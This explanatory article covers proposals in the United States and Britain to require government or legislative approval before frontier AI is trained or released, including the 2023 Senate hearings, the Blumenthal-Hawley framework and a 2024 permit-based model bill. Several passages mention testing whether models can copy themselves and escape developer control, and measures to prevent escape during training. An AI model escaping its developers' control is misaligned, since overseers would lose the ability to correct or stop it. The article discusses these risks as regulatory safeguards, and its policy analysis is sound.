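# Proposals to require government or legislative approval before frontier AI is trained or deployed

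## What an approval requirement is and who can hold the decision

An approval requirement is a law that bars a developer from training or releasing a powerful AI system until someone outside the company agrees. Since 2023, legislators and campaign groups in the United States and the United Kingdom have proposed several such laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The proposals include the licensing framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Two later measures, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 in the United States and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the United Kingdom, concern superintelligence, which is roughly AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, though each bill has its own definition.

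An approval gate is a legal rule that forbids training or deploying a covered system until a named body gives permission. Policy writers sometimes call a regime built on such a rule "approval regulation". *Certified Safe* (2024) uses that term and sets out a detailed design for such a regime, on the ground that earlier work had only suggested the possibility. A duty to report or test is not an approval gate, because a developer can meet it without needing permission to proceed. For example, the European Union's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes, but developers that do so don't need anyone's consent to go ahead.

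### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Bills that look alike in a headline can differ completely in effect. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. Which systems does the gate cover?
2. Which step does it block: training, deployment, or both?
3. Who may say yes?
4. What is the default, that is, what does the law permit or forbid if the body that may decide does nothing?

Whether a system needs approval usually depends on the amount of computation used to train it, as explained below. Deployment normally means making a system available outside the developer's custody. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that licensing at deployment has more precedent in other high-risk industries, but argues that it may be inadequate alone, because someone could steal or leak a model before the developer applies to release it. Under this definition, a company that needs approval only for deployment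 could also use the system internally without it. Licensing at the development stage would let a regulator require security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before a training run begins. However, the regulator would have to judge a system that does not exist yet and cannot be tested.

The default, meaning what happens if no one makes a decision, is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose two bills each give Congress a vote on whether a system may go ahead, and Congress never holds the vote. Under one bill the system stays illegal, while under the other it becomes legal when a deadline passes.

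### Who may say yes

The possible holders of the decision form a rough scale, from the company at one end to the elected legislature at the other.

Where there is no gate, the developer decides. Reporting duties may tell the government what is coming, but the choice remains the company's.

In a licensing system, the legislature writes the criteria into an Act, and an agency applies them to decide whether each developer or system gets a licence, also called a permit. Legislators can still influence the agency through means such as hearings and control of its budget, but they cannot decide whether it grants a particular licence. In *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 case about budget cuts, the US Supreme Court stated the principle that Congress can control the execution of its Acts "only indirectly—by passing new legislation" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for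 Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*, 2026).

A minister may hold the same power instead. In Britain ministers sit in Parliament and answer to it, so this brings the decision closer to elected politicians. But a minister with a licensing power can still give approval without a parliamentary vote.

Further along the scale, an agency or minister writes the rules, but the legislature must approve them before they take effect. The best-known American example is the REINS Act, a bill that members of Congress have introduced repeatedly. It has passed one house more than once but has not become law. It would require Congress to pass a resolution approving each "major rule" of a federal agency before the rule could take effect. Under such a scheme, the legislature normally approves a rule, such as the safety standard that a licensed model must meet, and the agency then applies it to each model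 without a legislative vote.

A statutory prohibition is a ban written into an Act that gives no one the power to grant exceptions. The ban might not mention a future vote, but it leaves the final decision with the legislature, because no agency or minister can permit the activity and the only way to make it lawful is to amend or repeal the Act. The principle in *Bowsher* applies to both licensing laws and bans, but they differ in what happens if Congress does nothing. An agency can keep granting licences until Congress passes a law to stop it, whereas anyone who wants to carry out a banned activity must first get Congress to pass a law allowing it.

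Drafting details can take the final decision away from the legislature again. A pause, or moratorium, is a ban that ends when a stated condition is met, such as a finding that systems of a certain kind are safe. Whoever certifies that the condition has been met then holds the decision, and that may well be an agency. A sunset clause makes a provision expire after a fixed time, so its effect depends on the provision. An agency whose licensing power is due to expire must return to the legislature for renewal, whereas development becomes lawful again when a ban expires unless legislators act in time.

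### How Congress approves or blocks

In the United States, a "decision of Congress" with legal force nearly always includes the President. Congress usually judges an executive proposal through a joint resolution, which both houses must pass and the President must sign, as with a bill. If the President vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of the members voting in each house pass it again, under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015). If all seats are filled and every member votes, that requires 290 representatives and 67 senators. In a March 2023 House debate (Congressional Record, 2023), one member pointed out that a resolution against a Biden administration rule on retirement investments had passed the House with 216 votes. That was 74 short of the number needed to override the President's veto.

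An executive proposal that requires a joint resolution of approval fails without one, whereas a joint resolution of disapproval stops an executive action that would otherwise take effect. The former statute on reorganising federal departments, as reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, set a strict approval requirement. A President's plan took effect only if both houses passed a resolution approving it within 90 days of continuous session and the President signed the resolution. If either house failed to act in that time, the law treated this as a refusal. The President's authority to submit such plans lapsed at the end of 1984.

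The choice between requiring approval and allowing disapproval matters because of the veto. The Congressional Research Service concludes that a disapproval would likely need two-thirds of both chambers to succeed, because a President will usually defend what the executive branch has done. The main exception is when a new President wants a predecessor's rule overturned. Presidents rarely veto an approval resolution, since the executive wanted the proposal, so the real decision is left to Congress. The drawbacks of requiring approval are that Congress may favour a proposal and still not find time for it, and that voting on frequent proposals takes up a great deal of legislative time.

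Senators can hold up most business by refusing to end debate, a practice known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 votes, so 41 senators can normally keep an AI ban from passing, or from being repealed once it has passed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. A statute can exempt a particular kind of resolution from the filibuster by limiting debate on it in advance. If a bill promises Congress a vote but has no such fast track, a minority of senators could prevent the vote.

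The 60-vote practice may not last, because it rests on the Senate's own rules and a party-line vote could end it. *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (KIOS, 2026) explained this while the President was pressing Republican senators to end the practice. By December, Democrats were preparing to resume control of the chamber, and *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) found them divided over the question too.

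Congress once had a simpler device, the legislative veto. Hundreds of statutes let one house, or both houses without the President, cancel an executive decision by resolution. The Supreme Court struck down the one-house veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), after the House had overturned the Attorney General's decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, which requires passage by both houses and presentation to the President. Two weeks later it applied the same result to two-house vetoes. Congress has kept writing such vetoes into law, nearly 1,000 between the decision and the end of 2013 by one survey, and some agencies comply for political reasons. Courts have generally struck out the veto and left the rest of the statute standing, so if an AI bill relied on one, the agency could keep its licensing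 power without the supervision Congress intended.

Whether *Chadha* also threatens approval requirements is unsettled. Critics of the REINS Act say one house could block a rule by withholding its consent, which amounts to a one-house veto. Defenders answer that nothing takes effect without both houses and the President, and that a house does not change anyone's rights by declining to pass something. The Congressional Research Service suggests the answer may depend on whether Congress is voting on a legal rule or only a proposal. On that reasoning, a law that bans covered systems and lets an agency only recommend exceptions to Congress would be easier to defend against a *Chadha* challenge than one that gives the agency power to license systems but makes each licence wait for a vote.

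### How Parliament approves or blocks

British Acts often leave details to ministers, who set them by regulation. Erskine May's *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, a chapter of the standard guide to parliamentary practice, describes the two main forms of parliamentary control. Under the affirmative procedure, regulations cannot take effect, or remain in effect, unless Parliament expressly approves them. Under the negative procedure, they stand unless either House votes to annul them within a time limit, usually 40 days. Either House can thus annul regulations on its own, a power that *Chadha* denies to each chamber of the US Congress. The Act that grants the power to make regulations also sets the procedure, and many instruments are subject to no parliamentary control.

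These powers have been weaker in practice than they appear on paper. About three-quarters of regulations follow the negative procedure, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*, under which the government need not give MPs time to debate a motion to annul. The Commons last annulled an instrument in 1979 and last refused to approve one under the affirmative procedure in 1978. The unelected House of Lords refused to approve one in 2015, which caused a controversy. Most affirmative instruments go to a committee of 16 to 18 MPs for at most 90 minutes, and the whole House then votes without debate. Members usually cannot amend the text, only accept or reject it.

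So requiring an affirmative vote changes the default, but a government with a Commons majority can expect to win that vote. An Act may also let urgent regulations take effect immediately and lapse only if Parliament does not approve them within a set period, typically 28 or 40 days. An AI system released during that period would be hard to recall.

### Compute thresholds and the systems they catch

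Most drafters use a compute threshold to define which systems an approval requirement covers. The law applies to systems trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is twice a threshold of 10²⁵ and a fifth of a threshold of 10²⁶, so OpenAI would have needed permission for GPT-4 under the lower threshold but not the higher one.

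The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have high-impact capabilities, while the US government's AI Diffusion Framework, an export control plan, proposed requirements for models above 10²⁶. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. It separates strict thresholds, above which training is prohibited, from lower ones that trigger licensing or monitoring. The strict thresholds vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Two of the four proposals would have prohibited GPT-4, and the other two would have subjected it to licensing or monitoring.

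How many models a threshold catches is partly guesswork, since many developers no longer publish what they used. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a figure that Epoch AI marks as speculative. The entries stop at about mid-2025, so the true totals are now higher. For later dates there are only projections:

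| Source | Date | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) | start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) | end of 2028 | 165 (90% interval 103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | – | 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) |

The two studies count different populations, and Epoch AI's covers only "notable" models, so their figures are not exactly comparable. On Epoch AI's median path, more than 50 new models a year would cross 10²⁶ between 2027 and 2030, about one a week. An agency could process that many applications, but Congress could hardly pass a joint resolution for each. An approval requirement that gives the legislature a vote on every system therefore needs either a much higher threshold or a narrower definition.

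A threshold also depends on developers reporting their computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 US order that required developers to report large training runs, created an independent technical way to check the computation a company declares. A developer might also stay under the threshold by splitting training across reporting boundaries or by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

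The main weakness of a compute threshold would remain even if every developer were scrupulous, because computation is a stand-in for capability and the relation between them keeps changing. Better algorithms, data and model designs let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a system as dangerous as those the legislature had in mind may later fall below the threshold it chose. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats compute as most useful as an initial filter to pick out models that need closer evaluation.

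Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing smaller ones that are equally capable, so somebody has to be able to revise it. If the Act gives that power to an agency or minister, they can exempt a whole class of systems from approval by raising the threshold, without granting a single licence. If only a later Act can change the threshold, the legislature keeps control over which systems are covered, but the threshold can change only as fast as the legislature can pass a new Act.

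## The Senate hearings of 2023 and the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework

In 2023 the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held a series of hearings on how to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In September the two senators published a framework for a law that would require developers of advanced models to get a licence from a new federal body. Congress has not enacted it, but in those months witnesses and senators discussed most of the arguments for and against licensing. They also explained why they wanted an agency rather than Congress to decide.

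### What the witnesses asked for in May

At the hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. He gave details when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Altman said he would create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He would also set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Finally, he would require audits by independent experts, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges of compliance.

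Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman where the threshold should lie. Altman answered that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest measure, though the figure would have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to persuade or manipulate people or to help create new biological agents.

The choice between a compute threshold and a capability threshold affects which step a law can block. A compute threshold can trigger a licence requirement before training starts, but a capability threshold is much better suited to licensing release, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Altman wanted licences for both training and release, and did not explain how a capability threshold would work for training.

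Read literally, Altman's example of a threshold based on persuasion might have covered existing models he meant to exempt. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing was for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything, and not for what models could do that year. But another witness had told the senators about research, not yet peer-reviewed, in which existing language models changed their users' opinions.

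Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, testified that AI systems should be reviewed before wide deployment, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs before they go on sale. The developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would examine that case. After release, an agency would monitor the product and could recall it.

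Marcus would have exempted research. He was worried about products that reach 100 million people without any external review, and said a company could release a system to a million or ten million people first and discover the problems sooner. A staged release makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as those from bad medical advice, but less so for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

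Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM called precision regulation. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that pose the greatest risks to people and society. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, assess the effects of high-risk uses, and test for bias. Hirono objected that the same general-purpose model can write both jokes and election disinformation, so regulating only uses may not be enough.

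Montgomery's opposition to licensing was milder than her opening statement suggested. Asked whether companies should need a licence to produce these tools, she replied "some of them, potentially, yes". She first said a new agency was unnecessary because existing regulators could act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware answered that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the powers they needed, and she agreed. Later she told Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency too.

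### Why senators wanted an agency, and why some doubted it

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, argued for licensing by comparing AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an AI agency that could issue and revoke licences and would be "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, said his time in both houses had convinced him that Congress could not keep up with the speed of technology. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, remarked that the Senate was designed to slow things down.

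These senators saw it as an advantage of licensing that Congress would not make individual decisions. Welch wanted Congress to define an agency's scope and then let the agency work within it. None of the senators at the hearing proposed that Congress vote on whether a system could go ahead.

Hawley was the most sceptical. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the American experience for a century. A captured regulator serves the industry it oversees, for example because its staff expect to work there later. Hawley instead proposed a federal law that would let anyone harmed by AI sue the company responsible. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, such as how to handle mass-produced misinformation. Hawley asked whether Marcus really thought the courts were slower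 than Congress, and argued that the threat of a lawsuit would influence companies long before any judgment.

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, questioned whether regulators would have the capacity to oversee AI companies. He said that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. He added that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and named the FDA among the agencies with a mixed record.

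The senators also considered a pause. In an open letter that spring, technology executives and researchers had called for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but told Hawley he would focus a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases. Altman thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach because it left open what would happen after six months. He preferred standards that a model must meet before training. Blumenthal warned that foreign competitors would not stop, and Booker said no body existed to enforce a pause. Licensing appealed to them partly because it would let development continue under conditions.

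### From the July hearing to the framework

By the hearing of 25 July 2023, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had made at the White House four days earlier, but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He saw agreement forming between the parties on several ideas, including a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development. He also wanted the agency to do its own research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape human control.

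The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) volume for the July hearing shows that all three witnesses favoured some control before release, but they differed on what it should apply to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that each new model should have to pass a rigorous set of safety tests before its public release. Outside testers and government experts on national security would carry out some of the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, proposed licensing people and organisations. Licence holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and independent auditors would check their work.

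Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing and also proposed compulsory recalls. If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, its developer would have to withdraw it until they could show that the violation would never happen again. Russell expected this to change how companies spend their money, because a company whose product might stay off the market indefinitely would have a strong reason to understand how the product works or to redesign it.

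The subcommittee held another hearing on 12 September. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal and Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* the same month.

### What the framework would have required

The framework, a short document from Senator Blumenthal's office, sets out principles for a future Act and has no legal force. Its first part calls for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Two groups of companies would have to register with that body: those that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and those that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information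 about its models and maintain four programmes:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- governance of the data it uses
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might receive the same enforcement powers. It would monitor technical developments and economic effects such as job losses, and maintain a public database of models and incidents. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to limit regulatory capture and the movement of officials between the agency and the industry.

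The rest of the framework covers liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection. People harmed by AI could sue, which was the remedy Hawley had preferred to the agency he doubted. Congress would also make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies.

The framework was incomplete as an approval gate because the senators gave two examples of the systems it covered but no threshold. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the legislation would have to include specific criteria for which high-risk systems need a licence. It wanted the oversight body to adjust the thresholds over time, which would have given that body the power to exempt systems as well as license them. CSET, a technology policy centre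 at Georgetown University, also noted that the key elements of licensing still needed to be defined.

The framework also doesn't make clear whether a company needs the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Testing must come before deployment, which suggests the licence is needed for release, but companies "developing" models must register, which could mean they need it before training. The conditions cover how a company must run itself, as in Bengio's proposal. They don't require a verdict on each model, which Amodei's proposal does. A company with the four programmes in place might therefore hold one licence and release several models under it. Developers would have to test their models, but the framework doesn't specify what result would count as passing, or who could stop a release if the result were bad.

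The oversight body would decide whether to grant licences. After passing the Act, Congress would have no part in those decisions and no vote on thresholds or rules, keeping only its usual indirect influence over an agency. The word "independent" suggests some distance from the President as well, although the senators did not say who would appoint the body's members or who could remove them.

The framework sets no deadline for deciding an application and no rule for what happens if the oversight body never answers. Under a licensing law, a company normally may not proceed without an answer, but a bill based on the framework could have treated an application as approved after 90 days. The framework also includes no specific penalty for operating without a licence and does not mention withdrawing one, a power that Altman and Graham had both considered essential.

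According to CSET, news reports at the time said the framework was expected to become a bill. The entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on text collected in September 2024. The same two senators later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the act includes a fine of $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part in its evaluation programme.

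### The arguments for licensing

The main reason to require permission in advance is that some harms cannot be undone. Amodei gave the most specific example, biological weapons. Making one requires some knowledge that isn't available in textbooks or through a search engine. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological misuse with outside experts, and found that AI tools could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it within two to three years. He presented this as an extrapolation from the company's own study.

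To be useful against a catastrophe such as a biological attack, the law has to apply beforehand, because a lawsuit would come too late and no company could pay for the damage. Hawley's point about the threat of litigation is stronger for ordinary harms, where a company has a reason to take care because it expects to be caught and to survive the judgment.

Recall is similarly limited because it works only while the developer controls the product. Bengio explained that once a company publishes a pretrained model, others can adapt it for a new purpose at very little cost, compared with perhaps $100 million to train one from scratch. No agency could then collect all the copies. His argument supports requiring approval before release, and also before training if the model might be stolen before it is released.

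Senators Blumenthal, Durbin and Coons all said that Congress had acted too late or not at all while social media platforms grew, and they did not want to repeat the mistake with AI. This is a good argument for acting early, but not for choosing licensing over other early measures, such as the liability law that Hawley preferred.

Supporters also pointed out that governments already license other dangerous products. Marcus cited medicines, Graham and Welch cited nuclear reactors, and Amodei compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed. Altman called the nuclear comparison a great analogy. Russell rejected the idea that such rules stifle innovation, arguing that a system that harms people is not good AI.

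AI regulators lacked the means to calculate risk that nuclear regulators had. Russell recalled that designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to a million years, and then to ten million. Regulators could demand this because engineers understood the materials and designs well enough to calculate the risk. Russell said that the understanding of AI systems was still at a very early stage, and Amodei said that developers could not easily detect all of a system's bad behaviours without first deploying it widely, which is what creates the risk. Amodei warned that without reliable measurement, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

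The effect of a licensing law depends on what developers must do to get a licence. If they must prove that a model is safe, and nobody knows how to prove it, the law is in effect a ban until the science improves. Russell was willing to accept something close to that for the behaviours on his list, and said that the difficulty of preventing them was no excuse. If developers only have to carry out tests, they can meet the requirement with tests that miss the danger. The framework was closer to this second kind of law, because it asked for a testing programme but set no standard for the results. Amodei's answer was to combine the rules with funding for research on measurement, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.

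### The arguments against licensing

When Welch asked the May witnesses what could go wrong with an agency, Marcus cited regulatory capture. He feared a system that looks like regulation but does little except burden small companies so heavily that only big ones can comply. Altman shared the concern, saying that OpenAI could handle a burden that a smaller company couldn't. Blumenthal also warned that rules can help large companies grow and keep out competitors.

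Altman proposed setting the licensing threshold high enough to exempt start-ups, independent researchers and small open-source projects. The strictest rules would then fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, but a newcomer trying to catch up with them would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Altman expected few companies to be able to afford frontier models in any case, and told Booker that a small number is easier to watch. Marcus was more worried by that prospect, because a handful of companies could influence what people believe, using training data that outsiders could not inspect.

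The framework's conflict-of-interest rules address only part of this problem. They might stop an official from favouring a future employer, but they do not reduce small companies' compliance costs. In July, Blumenthal said that private lawsuits can also restrain a captured agency. Under the framework, a person harmed by a licensed model could sue even if the oversight body did nothing.

The next objection was that the government lacked the expertise to judge frontier models. In May, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing, and Altman said that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether other qualified people existed, and Altman offered to send recommendations. An agency that relies on the companies it licenses to suggest its staff will find it hard to stay independent of them, but one that recruits only people with no ties to them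 may struggle to fill its posts.

Russell said in July that no government agency could match the resources going into AI. He had seen estimates of $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence, which he put at about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. But a regulator does not need to match a company's spending if the company has to produce the evidence itself, as it would under Marcus's safety case and Russell's recall rule. The agency would still need enough skilled people to recognise a weak case, so Blumenthal's warning about resources still applies.

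Licensing could also harm open models, which a developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify them. Altman praised the open-source community and did not want a new law to slow it down, but he added that a smaller model can still cause great harm. Bengio thought the danger came from the openness itself. He told Blumenthal that one immediate step would be to avoid releasing more large pretrained models openly, and that governments could make this happen because very few companies could build them.

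Altman was speaking about smaller projects and Bengio about the largest models, so their positions are compatible until an open developer reaches the frontier. Such a developer could not comply with a licence that required control over the model after release, such as the ability to recall it. A condition that appears neutral could therefore ban large open models without the legislature voting on whether to ban them. Blumenthal and Hawley did not mention open models in their licensing section.

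Altman's first answer to Welch was that regulation might slow American companies so much that China or another country made faster progress. Graham thought no arrangement would be right unless it dealt with China, and Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over developers abroad. Altman suggested that the United States could lead on international standards because of its influence over chip supply and the leading companies, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Russell, who had visited Chinese AI institutions a month before the July hearing, thought the threat they posed at the time was slightly overstated, though he did not doubt China's ambition to lead.

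### How OpenAI's position changed

Altman's support for licensing in 2023 was unusual for the head of a company that would have needed a licence. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, and he told the Senate Commerce Committee that he opposed requiring government approval before release.

This is difficult to reconcile with his earlier testimony. In 2023 he wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, and wanted an agency that could revoke a developer's licence. He had already warned of falling behind China, but he then treated that danger as a reason to design the agency carefully, not to do without one.

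OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. Such rules need not require prior approval, since a company that only has to test and report still decides whether to release its model. OpenAI would be returning to Altman's 2023 proposal only if it supported rules that let someone outside the company refuse permission.

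## Two drafts of 2024 that turned licensing into statute

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework left open which models would need a licence, at what stage, and what would happen if the agency never answered. Two drafts from 2024 settled many of these points. In April the Center for AI Policy, which had supported the framework, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. In December Senator Mitt Romney of Utah and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center's draft would require developers to obtain separate permits for training and release. The senators' bill grew out of a plan for licensing, but it would let a developer release a model unless an official forbids it.

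### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

A model bill is one that an outside group writes in the hope that legislators will adopt it. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private AI companies lack the right incentives to address the risk fully. He wanted a federal law to monitor frontier systems and a government ready to step in quickly in an emergency.

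The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the draft section by section in *RTFB* and quoted its most disputed clauses. By his account, it would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers:

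| Level of concern | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 10²⁴ operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10²⁴ operations, and not in a higher tier | Register a training plan and test the system every month |
| High | Any system with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high | The agency must write a definition within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency must write within 30 months |

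The draft uses computation only to separate the low tier from the medium one, and the agency could change the initial 10²⁴ figure. A system enters the high tier because of what it can do or how close it is to the frontier. Altman's proposal for capability thresholds had faced the problem that nobody can test a model before it exists. The draft addresses this with the monthly tests. If a medium-concern system scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern.

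Existing systems would be exempt. Developers of specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz doubted that image generators belonged on the fast-track list, and thought the test should be a system's underlying capabilities rather than its stated use.

### A large model in the permit system

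If a developer had planned to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would have been at the frontier and therefore high-concern, because no model released by April 2024 is known to have used that many. Once training runs of that size became common, the model's tier would have depended on its capabilities.

The developer needs separate permits for four things, which are hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and deployment. The hardware permit covers a specific collection of chips, and adding substantially to that collection requires a new application. To get the hardware permit, the developer must explain how it will check its customers' identities and protect the site against hacking and physical theft.

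For the training permit, the developer has to submit:

- the maximum capabilities it intends the system to have, and why these are safe
- a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop during training
- a plan for what to do if the predictions fail, including a complete halt and a report to the government
- a maximum computing budget and a schedule
- measures to stop the model escaping during training and to detect unauthorised access
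- a list of who in the company and the government will receive which information, and when

Three human officials called "AI Judges" decide on the application. The agency picks them at random from officials appointed by the Administrator, and private technical evaluators help them. The judges can grant the permit, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions.

Under the draft, judges score each application against rubrics that the agency writes and updates, rather than a fixed list of grounds for refusal. The agency also sets the passing score, and it can require outside audits, security tests, limits on computation, watermarks and liability insurance. Because the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation count towards the score, a company could satisfy every technical requirement and still fail. Mowshowitz supported most of the draft's aims but disliked the scoring. He preferred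 clear requirements, because officials could use a score to favour insiders or punish a company they disliked, and a company might spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved.

The judges have 60 days to decide. The draft allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline, but Mowshowitz reports no rule that treats an application as approved if the deadline passes without a decision. Since using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be an offence, the developer would presumably have to keep waiting. Adding features not in the original application would require a new one.

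Once training ends, the developer needs a permit to keep that set of weights, and then another to deploy the final version to a specified set of users. Under the deployment rubric, the developer must provide evidence that the system is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, meaning that it reliably behaves as intended. The developer must also plan to trace the system's use, stop others from making it more dangerous, and shut it down if necessary. The judges consider whether the system could help someone build a biological weapon, spread by itself or speed up AI research.

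If the judges refuse, the developer can appeal to a permanent board, which may review the case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because criminal courts give defendants repeated chances in order to protect the innocent, whereas the worst error here would be to approve a dangerous model. Jules Robins, who read the draft at Mowshowitz's request, noted that a second official would have legal standing to argue that the agency's head had not been cautious enough.

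A developer that trains after its application is refused commits a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while one that trains without applying commits only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this rewards companies for not applying.

### Emergency powers and the part left to Congress

The President could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk related to AI. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Only Congress could extend the emergency, so the measures would lapse after a year if it did nothing. Congress would find it harder to end an emergency early, because the President who declared it could normally veto the attempt.

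Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the emergency powers. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe, the Center's director, accused him of inflating their duration to six months and said that they "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". Green-Lowe's figure and Mowshowitz's are compatible if the agency's head can act alone for two months, the President can then continue the measures for up to a year, and Congress must approve any longer period.

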